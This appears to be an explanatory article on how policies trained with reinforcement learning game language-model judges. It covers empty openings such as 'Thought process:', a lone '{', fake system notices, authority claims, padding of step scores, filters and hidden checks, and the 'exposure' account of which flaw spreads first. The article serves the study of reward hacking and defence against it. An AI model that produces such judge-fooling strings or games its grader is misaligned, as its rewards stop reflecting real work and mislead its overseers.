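# How language-model judges are gamed in reinforcement learning, and how researchers filter and check their rewards

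## What a language-model judge does in reinforcement learning and how it can be gamed

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scorer gives it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. AI developers apply this method to large language models that have already learned to predict text, often to improve their mathematics, programming and general helpfulness. The scorer can be a person, a program or a second language model, which researchers call a judge or grader. The judge reads the output and gives a verdict, which the training software converts into the reward. The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which in this case are words.

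A language-model judge costs less than a human grader and can grade work that no program can. But the policy's reward depends on the judge's verdict, which can be wrong. If a judge accepts some kind of bad output, training can make that kind of output more common. The reward then rises without any improvement in what its designers wanted it to measure, which is called reward hacking.

### One training step

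*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into sampling, scoring, normalization and an update. Given a mathematics problem, for example, the policy produces several outputs, say eight, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The judge reads each output together with the problem and sometimes a reference answer, which is known to be correct. It writes "correct" or "incorrect", and the software records a 1 or a 0. The algorithm then compares each reward with the average of the eight and adjusts the policy's parameters slightly, so that the words of above-average outputs become more probable and those of below-average outputs less so. A small experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) ran 300 such steps, each with 32 prompts and eight outputs per prompt, or 256 verdicts per step.

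In this set-up, the policy receives only the judge's score, so a sound solution and a sentence that fools the judge count the same if both earn a 1.

Some reward schemes do more than mark answers right or wrong. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Their judges returned a probability that an answer was right. Answers above a threshold received a reward of 1, answers below it received 0, and "I don't know" received 0.5, so guessing was better than saying "I don't know" only when the judge was likely to accept the guess. The choice of threshold matters a good deal.

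### Why use a judge, and why score unfinished work

Developers tend to prefer a program to a model judge when a program can check the output. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using both. Rules checked mathematics answers in a fixed format, and a compiler ran test cases on code. A model compared free-form answers with a reference and scored creative writing, where no reference exists. For the reasoning tasks of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used no learned reward models, because its researchers had seen policies hack them in large-scale training.

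That choice is available only for tasks with checkable answers, and an essay or a piece of advice has no answer key. Even in mathematics, a rule may reject a correct answer because of its wording, which is one reason to have a model compare answers instead. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, adds that human annotation is expensive and hard to scale.

A judge can also score intermediate text, such as a reasoning step, a hint, a plan, a critique or a tutor's turn in a conversation. One reason is to give the policy more frequent feedback. If a thirty-step solution is rewarded only at the end, the policy gets one score for all thirty steps, and it learns nothing if it never reaches a right answer. A score for each step can show where the solution went wrong. Developers often train a special model, called a process reward model, to score the steps.

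The other motive for scoring steps is that a right answer can rest on bad reasoning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an early comparison on school-level mathematics, in which a reward model picked the best of many candidate solutions, with no training of the policy. Scoring steps instead of whole solutions barely changed the share of wrong final answers, from 14.8% to 14.1%, but reduced errors in the intermediate steps from 4.4% to 3.5%. The case for step scores is weaker in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues report that rewards for the outcome alone sometimes do better, and that some policies trained on step scores learned to pad their solutions with correct but useless steps.

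### How much one verdict counts

Many of the experiments on judges use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its central quantity is the advantage, which determines how strongly the update pushes each output up or down:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The group is the set of outputs for one prompt. Suppose the judge accepts one output of eight. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, so the accepted output's reward of 1 is 0.875 above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.354, gives an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge instead accepts four of the eight, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.535, and each accepted output gets an advantage of about 0.9.

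| Accepted, of eight | Advantage of each accepted output | Advantage of each rejected output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

(These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven. With the version that divides by eight, 2.5 becomes 2.65 and 0.9 becomes 1.0.)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards as a source of bias, because it raises advantages on questions where nearly all the outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. This is often useful when the scorer is accurate, since a lone success on a hard problem is worth learning from. But when the judge is fallible, the apparent success may be a wrong answer that the judge accepted, and GRPO reinforces it just as strongly.

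An output can have a large advantage even when the prompt's whole update is small. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the strength of the whole update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. It is greatest when the verdicts split evenly and zero when they are unanimous. In a group of eight, their formula gives a multiplier of 0.33 for one acceptance and 0.5 for an even split. But a single accepted output receives all of the upward push, while in the even split four outputs share it. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so an accepted output's advantage is 0.875 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The rare acceptance still has the larger advantage, though by a smaller factor.

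Lyu and colleagues found training results that fit this arithmetic, using a small policy they had first fine-tuned to produce known gaming phrases occasionally. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled by such phrases accepted 19% to 23% of outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an accepted output had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems. Gaming took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

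### What the judge reports and what is true

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Every accepted output is either correct or wrong, so the share of all outputs that the judge accepts is a sum of two parts:

acceptance = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

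If a policy is right 20% of the time, and its judge has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 60%, then out of 100 outputs the judge accepts 19 of the 20 correct ones and 48 of the 80 wrong ones. The success rate according to the judge is 67%, while the true rate is 20%, a judge–truth gap of 47 points. Of the 67 outputs that earn a reward, 48 are wrong, or about 72%.

The gap is the share of false acceptances minus the share of false rejections, here 48 − 1. It cannot exceed the share of outputs that are wrong, and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses this limit to work out which training set-ups are exposed. A small gap does not prove that a judge is good, because the two kinds of error cancel. For example, a judge that wrongly accepts ten outputs in a hundred and wrongly rejects ten others has a gap of zero.

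Yue and Vance give an example of a judge that did damage only by rejecting correct answers. They had made it strict so that its student would learn to abstain when unsure, but it rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the researchers asked the student new questions about former states whose capitals it had known before, and it replied "I don't know" to 98% of them. When they blocked those words, it gave the right capital 94% of the time. The loss did not show in the student's accuracy or its overall rate of abstention.

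A false-positive rate of 60% may not do much harm if the errors are random. Rad and colleagues show in a mathematical model of GRPO that the direction of learning depends only on the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If the difference is positive, accuracy rises and the errors only slow learning down; if it is negative, wrong outputs take over. In their experiments on Python programming, with artificial errors added to the reward, learning changed direction at the predicted point. The judge in the example has a true-positive rate of 95%, so the difference is 35 percentage points, and random errors at these rates would slow learning but not reverse it.

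But a judge's errors are seldom random. The 60% false-positive rate is an average over many kinds of wrong output, and the policy can change how often it produces each kind. Lyu and colleagues point out that a kind of output becomes more common, on average, when the judge accepts it more often than the rest of its group. If the overall acceptance rate is 67%, ordinary wrong answers accepted 60% of the time slowly become less common. Wrong answers in a style that the judge always accepts become more common, and do so faster than correct answers accepted 95% of the time. As that style spreads, the false-positive rate rises towards 100%, so a judge that looked safe before training becomes unsafe. This can only happen if the policy first produces the style by chance, because training only reinforces what the policy already produces.

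### Reward hacking, formally

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a precise definition. Let one reward function be the true one and another the proxy, the stand-in that training uses. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

where each expression is the policy's expected total reward. In words, a move that looks like progress by the proxy is a step back in truth.

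Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second plan does twice as much good. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, a worse plan never scores higher than a better one, so an incomplete reward can be safe even though it ignores the kitchen.

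A judge whose error rates differ between policies easily fails the test. Suppose one policy solves 40% of its problems and writes its wrong answers plainly, so the judge accepts only 10% of them. If the judge accepts 95% of correct answers, it accepts 44% of this policy's answers overall. The policy from the earlier example solves only 20% of its problems, but the judge accepts 67% of its answers. The judge therefore scores the second policy higher, even though it solves half as many problems.

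Skalse and colleagues then asked when a proxy is unhackable. If action probabilities can vary freely in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so rates all policies equally. For a finite list of policies, imperfect but unhackable proxies exist, with a minor exception that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later pointed out. Training changes a language model's probabilities by small continuous amounts, which looks more like the first case, but a real network cannot reach every conceivable policy, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

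The definition is also strict, because it counts any bad reversal that exists, even one that training may never find. But it requires the true reward to fall. In experiments with judges, accuracy often stays flat while the judge's acceptance rate rises. The looser everyday meaning of reward hacking also covers those cases.

The classic study of overoptimization, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), predates the use of judges in GRPO. It examined learned reward models, which output a score and no written verdict. Since human labels are expensive, the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores.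 A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did little more than stopping early would have done. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the distance a policy can safely move from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy.

### Three routes to an unearned reward

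The simplest way to game a judge is to produce an output that it wrongly accepts, such as a confident wrong answer or, in the oddest cases, an opening phrase with no answer after it. In Yue and Vance's experiments, success with specific wrong answers mostly failed to carry over to new questions. Judges rewarded their own students' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. In contrast, training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to long answers on new questions in all eight runs. Flaws involving the form of an output are probably more dangerous, because a policy can exploit them on every prompt.

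Answer leakage works differently, and the acceptance formula does not catch it. Suppose the policy writes hints and earns a reward when a second model, the solver, uses them to answer a problem correctly. The policy can put the answer in the hint. The judge then correctly marks the solver's answer as right, so the judge–truth gap is zero, but the policy has earned the reward by giving away the answer instead of helping the solver work it out. A more accurate judge of final answers would not fix this. The same problem can occur when a tutor model is trained with a simulated student.

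In self-judging, the policy or a copy of it grades the policy's answers. This requires no labels and no stronger model, but the writer and judge have the same misconceptions, so the false-positive rate may be highest on the wrong answers the policy is most likely to give. In a milder form of self-reward, Yue and Vance rewarded a policy for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training. On new questions, it did about as well as when it was trained with an answer key. The vote was fixed before training, so the policy could not change it by writing more persuasive answers.

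### Filters and independent checks

Within the training step, a filter looks for outputs that seem to have won their reward unfairly, and removes them or their reward before the update. The filter can be a rule that rejects a known phrase, or another model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a model that scores each output from 0 to 10 for signs of gaming. The model is told to judge each output by what it does and disregard any claims it makes about itself.

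Filters also make mistakes, and GRPO makes some of them harmful. If the judge accepts only one output in a group of eight and the filter cancels its reward, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. That is the right result if the output was a fake, but if it was a real solution, the policy loses the most useful training signal in the batch. Because a filter affects the reward, a policy can also learn to get past it, as it can with the judge.

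An independent check is kept out of the reward, so it doesn't affect the policy's updates. Researchers use it to tell whether a rising reward reflects better work. The strongest form is a hidden check, a test of correctness that neither the policy nor the judge sees. Lyu and colleagues used a program that compared each final answer with the reference, and it agreed with a manual audit on 195 of 200 outputs. Once such a check is added to the reward, the policy starts to optimize against it, and the check is no longer independent.

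When a task has no checkable answer, researchers have only a weaker option, a second judge that takes no part in the training. It helps only if it makes different mistakes from the training judge, and often it does not. Yue and Vance compared four judges from four developers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, and training on a majority vote of five judges again lost the former-state capitals. Judges can also wrongly accept the same outputs. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies learned to write adversarial outputs that did well with a separate "gold-standard" judge and also scored highly on a widely used public benchmark.

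## Answer checkers that accept an empty opening phrase

Even a judge that holds a reference answer, and so only has to decide whether two answers match, can accept an output that contains no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy, the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, against a judge of this kind, the larger Qwen2.5-72B. The training set had 30,000 questions, with four outputs for each. The training collapsed, and the outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), leaving only openings such as "Solution" with no solution after them. When the researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, it wrote "Thought Process:" and stopped on 94% of them. The judge rated about 90% of the policy's outputs correct.

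The run used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, so a collapse like this doesn't require GRPO's group comparison. If a judge accepts an empty opening nine times in ten, giving only the opening earns a higher average reward than trying to solve any question that the policy gets right less than 90% of the time.

### How often judges accept an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues then tested judges without training a policy. They chose ten empty answers: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in three mathematics test sets and two general ones, about 18,000 questions in all. Each judge saw the question, the empty answer and the reference answer, and every acceptance was a false positive.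 In the prompt for the general-purpose models, the researchers included an instruction to reject any solution that was unclear or incomplete.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one phrase on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
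| General-Verifier (trained as a judge) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer judges can do much better, as later results show.

Acceptance rates varied widely by phrase and subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 58% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, but to almost none of the questions in a mixed-subject set. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 54% of grade-school problems and a comma on 0.3%. Banning these phrases would not have helped much, because close variants also worked. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for ones that resembled their English phrases and found "Let's do this step by step.", which fooled GPT-4o on half of the grade-school problems.

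### Judge size, reasoning and the prompt

Larger judges were not consistently better at rejecting empty answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with GPT-4o's only slightly more often than chance. The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

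Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. The researchers occasionally saw Claude 4 do this. If they are right, hiding the question from the judge should help, and it did in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 88% to zero on grade-school problems and from 79% to 3% on MATH, but only from 62% to 50% on one of the general test sets. Hiding the question also has a drawback on general test sets, because a judge often needs it to tell whether two free-form answers mean the same thing.

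Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt is also an unreliable fix. Lyu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B and instructed it to reject nonsense, yet it accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of 471 mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues had measured 12% for the same model and phrase on MATH, also without the question but with a different prompt. The problems differed too, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a judge's false-positive rate stays the same when its prompt is reworded.

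Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five of its verdicts gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting empty phrases fell from 67% to 51%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 40%. On grade-school problems, the smaller model's rate rose from 13% to 88%. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but not one that the judge makes most of the time.

### Training a judge on empty answers

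Zhao and colleagues also repaired the judge. They started with 160,000 training examples from earlier work, each containing a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. They drew 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. Such a sentence might mention the need to find the mode, median and average without giving any of their values. The researchers labelled all 20,000 sentences wrong and made sure that none matched the ten test phrases. They then fine-tuned the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples. The added sentences are hard negatives, which are wrong examples that closely resemble right ones.

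The repaired 7B judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% in its worst case. The 32B judge accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% in its worst case. A judge could reach such low rates by rejecting everything, so five of the researchers also graded 500 ordinary answers by hand, and the team measured how well each judge agreed with those grades. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the 7B judge scored 0.90, the same as GPT-4o, and the 32B judge scored 0.87.

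Ordinary training in judging seems to have removed most of the weakness, and the new truncated examples seem to have removed most of the rest. The untrained 7B model accepted 12.6% of the empty answers on average. An earlier judge, built from the same model with only the original 160,000 examples, accepted 1.1% on average and 11.5% in the worst case.

Zhao and colleagues tested their repaired judges on fixed answers but did not train a policy against them. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained policies against a judge that they had first trained on their own negative examples. None of ten GRPO runs on MATH collapsed with this judge, compared with five of ten with the untreated judge.

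A one-off repair can still miss flaws that nobody has thought of. *Cooper* (2025) describes a method that alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model throughout the run. The reward model learns from pairs of correct and incorrect responses to the same question. The aim is to fix weaknesses before the policy has time to exploit them. But a rule has to confirm that each incorrect response is incorrect, so the method suits tasks where a rule could already do much of the checking.

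### A better judge that did worse

Rule-based checkers tend to make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs that compare mathematical answers. About 99% or more of the answers they accepted were correct. But on the hardest of four data sets they rejected 12% to 22% of the correct answers, for example 45° where the reference was π/4. On general science questions they rejected 42% to 65% of the correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of four configurations of such programs, which accepted between 54% and 95% of answers mathematically identical to the reference, depending on the configuration.

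Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches by having a program check each answer first and a model check only the answers the program had rejected. With a small general-purpose model from DeepSeek as the second checker, the trained policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the program alone.

They then fine-tuned the second checker on about 20,000 examples of judging. On the answers that the program had rejected, its true-positive rate rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. Despite these gains, the fine-tuned checker worked worse in reinforcement learning. After about 450 steps the reward surged, and accuracy, as judged independently by GPT-4o, later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. The checker caused no such failure without fine-tuning,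 although in direct tests it accepted lone symbols 24% of the time, compared with 30% after fine-tuning.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure with another small judge that was given the true answer. The policy added surplus brackets and HTML tags, and the judge's score rose quickly while accuracy on test questions peaked early. Penalizing large gradients prevented the worst of this, as did penalizing movement far from the starting policy, but the gradient penalty led to better final accuracy.

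xVerify-3B, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, held up in Huang and colleagues' training runs. It accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in each of six representative categories of empty or manipulative answers, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's during training. The researchers suggest that a misleading answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, and that training purely to sort right from wrong teaches a judge to ignore surface features. The second reason seems more important, because many of the general-purpose models in Zhao and colleagues' main test were easy to fool even though they also had to reply with a bare yes or no.

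### Which flaw will a policy find?

Huang and colleagues had no firm explanation for why their policy exploited the fine-tuned checker and left the original alone. They guessed that the policy was too weak to exploit the original's flaws. Lyu and colleagues have a more precise account, based on how many rewards a pattern can be expected to earn per training step. They call this number the pattern's exposure:

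exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

The runs had 256 outputs per step. If the policy writes a pattern in 2% of its outputs and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the pattern earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of outputs and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The first pattern should therefore spread first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

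To test this, the researchers needed a policy that wrote such patterns at known rates. Their small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced them in only 19 of 174,760 sampled outputs. So they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with 14 kinds of empty or manipulative text, such as "{", "Thought process:", a bare claim to be correct or a fake system notice. They made three starting policies this way and rotated each pattern's share of the examples among 0.3%, 1.2% and 4%, so that every pattern had each share once. Before training, they measured how often each policy wrote each pattern and how often each judge accepted it on 471 problems, and they recorded the resulting exposures as predictions.

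Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, the three starting policies and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Another nine used three more judges on the hard problems, and the last three used a policy with no planted patterns. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a hidden check recorded which answers were correct. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of outputs that showed it and were wrong but accepted was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

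Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern that spread first had the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the starting frequency. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest starting frequency in only two. In five runs, it was highest on neither measure.

The false-positive rate alone did better on an easier task, separating the patterns that a policy exploited at some point from those it never did. Given one pattern of each kind from the 24 core runs, the false-positive rate ranked the exploited one higher 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. Testing the judge alone is therefore worthwhile, though it often misidentifies the flaw that a policy will exploit first.

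Exposure also roughly indicated when a pattern would take off. Patterns took off after receiving between 234 and 804 rewards, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs.

Planting 14 patterns at once replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which the pattern with the higher exposure ranked lower on one of exposure's two factors, frequency in the policy's outputs and the judge's acceptance rate. At the start of one run, the policy claimed authority for its answer in 2.1% of outputs, and the judge accepted 61% of those. The rival pattern, a claim of correctness with an empty justification, appeared in 0.6% of outputs, and the judge accepted 90% of those. The claim of authority had the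 higher exposure, 3.3 compared with 1.4, and took off first, at step 60. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take off first in all six runs.

The same explanation fits Huang and colleagues' original and fine-tuned checkers. In Lyu and colleagues' test, the fine-tuned checker accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%. When training used identical starting policies and hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned checker in all three runs and the original in one.

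### Patches, takeovers and hard problems

To simulate a developer blocking a known flaw, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change the outcome, because the policy had originally exploited a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that had taken off first, and the policy switched to another after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

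The one prediction that failed did so because exposure doesn't account for how often the judge accepts the policy's outputs overall. It favored the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge was already accepting 26% of all the policy's outputs, so a notice received barely more reward than an average output and stayed rare.

This also partly explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. The judges accepted far fewer outputs on those problems, so a pattern accepted 60% of the time was well above average and each acceptance carried a large advantage. On easy problems the same pattern was slightly below average, and some patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never became common. Using a score that accounts for average acceptance, the researchers identified the same first patterns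 in the main runs as they had with exposure, and were better able to recognize the patterns that would stay rare.

The average also changes as a pattern spreads, which explains why a second pattern sometimes took over from the first. Suppose nearly every output in a group is "{", which the judge accepts 69% of the time. The group's average is then about 69%, so "{" no longer has an advantage, but "Thought process:" does, because the same judge accepts it 86% of the time. In both runs with this pair, "{" took off first and "Thought process:" had replaced it by step 300. In all six runs with a second takeoff, the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. A second pattern can take over only if the policy still writes it, and in one run the pattern that the judge accepted more often had already disappeared.

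### How far these results reach

The evidence on exposure comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. More importantly, the researchers had planted the patterns. In the three runs without planting, no pattern took off. At the policy's natural rate, exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times too low for a pattern to take off, even if the judge had accepted every such output. The experiments therefore test which flaw a policy exploits first when it already writes several of the patterns, but not how often it starts writing them by itself.

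The policies of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues did learn their empty answers unaided. Those policies were larger than that of Lyu and colleagues, and they were base models, which have not had the extra training that makes a model follow instructions. Huang and colleagues also sampled 8,192 outputs per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues. At that scale, a pattern as rare as 19 in 174,760 would appear about once a step. The larger number of samples may explain much of the difference, but nobody has tested this.

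Judges have improved as well, though unevenly. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the other 12 strings. Its highest exposure would have been below 0.17, so they did not train a policy against it. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 85% of problems. All 14 strings come from papers published in 2025, so a judge that rejects them may still have flaws that nobody has catalogued.

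### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, few of which are empty. Suppose that 1% of a policy's outputs follow a pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time, and that it judges all other outputs correctly. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, it would make about nine mistakes, so its accuracy would be 99.1%. With 256 outputs a step, the pattern's exposure would be 2.3, which is above the level at which patterns spread rapidly in Lyu and colleagues' main runs.

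Real judges can also be accurate on ordinary answers and still be easy to exploit. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, had a kappa of 0.88 with the human graders, about the same as the repaired judges, yet it accepted two-thirds of the empty answers. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker was right on 98% of ordinary answers and the original on 93%, but policies exploited the fine-tuned one more often. Across the 24 core runs, accuracy predicted where exploitation would occur worse than chance. With only four judges, this result may be partly luck, but it doesn't support choosing a judge by its accuracy.

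Training also changes what the judge has to grade. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, isolated this effect by adding known flaws to a perfect arithmetic checker. Random errors again only slowed learning. When the checker accepted any output containing a certain word, the result depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic and stopped improving once nearly every output earned a reward. With "python", it learned to write code-like text with a made-up result, and lost the ability to do the arithmetic. This collapse could begin when the false-positive rate was still very low. The policy didn't exploit a word that the checker accepted only half the time.

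Testing the starting policy as well as the judge would be more useful. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 samples for each starting policy and set of problems, about 5% of what one training run generates, to find every pattern that was later the first to spread in their main runs. Such a test covers only the patterns someone has thought to look for, and it describes the policy only before training. A hidden check during training can catch the rest if a program can verify the task's answers.

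## Graders of individual reasoning steps

Even a perfect checker of final answers can reward unsound reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied correct answers from a four-billion-parameter policy that had been rewarded only for its final answers. Annotators found six kinds of flaw in its working. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Elsewhere the policy stated a general rule after testing a few numbers, or assumed that a triangle was equilateral when that happened to be the case the answer depended on. Some solutions were right by numerical coincidence, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The "miracle steps" of the title, with 21 cases, are sudden jumps from confused or invalid working to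 the correct result.

To find out where the miracle steps came from, the researchers made the policy answer without showing any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The researchers think the policy had probably memorized some answers during pretraining. A reward for the final answer reinforces a memorized answer as strongly as one the policy worked out.

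How often models reach correct answers by unsound reasoning depends on the task. Mang and colleagues gave stronger models from 2025 a set of 32 problems that their own policy had only ever solved by unsound reasoning. GPT-5 reasoned unsoundly in 4 of its 29 correct answers and o4-mini in 12 of its 25, but the researchers had picked these problems because they were troublesome. On 500 ordinary competition problems, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare in every model they tested. They were much more common when models had to choose the better of two responses, where a guess is right half the time. A flawed critique accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of those made by a small specialized judge. The case for grading the reasoning is therefore strongest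 where answers are easy to guess or recall.

Grading a model's reasoning can help. When Mang and colleagues rewarded whole solutions using a rubric for each problem, miracle steps (jumps to a correct answer without a valid derivation) fell by 71%. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition for US high-school students, the share of problems that the policy solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

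### How step scores become a reward

A process reward model reads the problem and the solution so far, and scores the newest step. Software first has to split the solution into steps, often at blank lines or markers that the policy writes, so the policy controls where each step begins and ends.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a step score. Some graders estimate a step's value, which is the probability that a solution continuing from there will reach the right answer. Developers can measure this by sampling many continuations and counting the successes. Other graders predict whether the step itself is correct. The two scores can differ, since restating the problem is correct but brings the answer no closer.

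The training software also needs a rule for combining the step scores. Suppose a grader gives the five steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, where the 0.2 is for a mistake in the third step. The policy could add ten padding steps, each worth 0.9.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one wrong | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus ten padding steps | 12.8 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
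| Five sound steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One harmless sentence at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores gives the padded wrong solution almost three times the reward of the sound one. Padding also raises the average, though by less, and doesn't change the minimum. But both the average and the minimum give a single harmless sentence the same reward as a complete and correct solution.

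### Replacing the sum with the minimum

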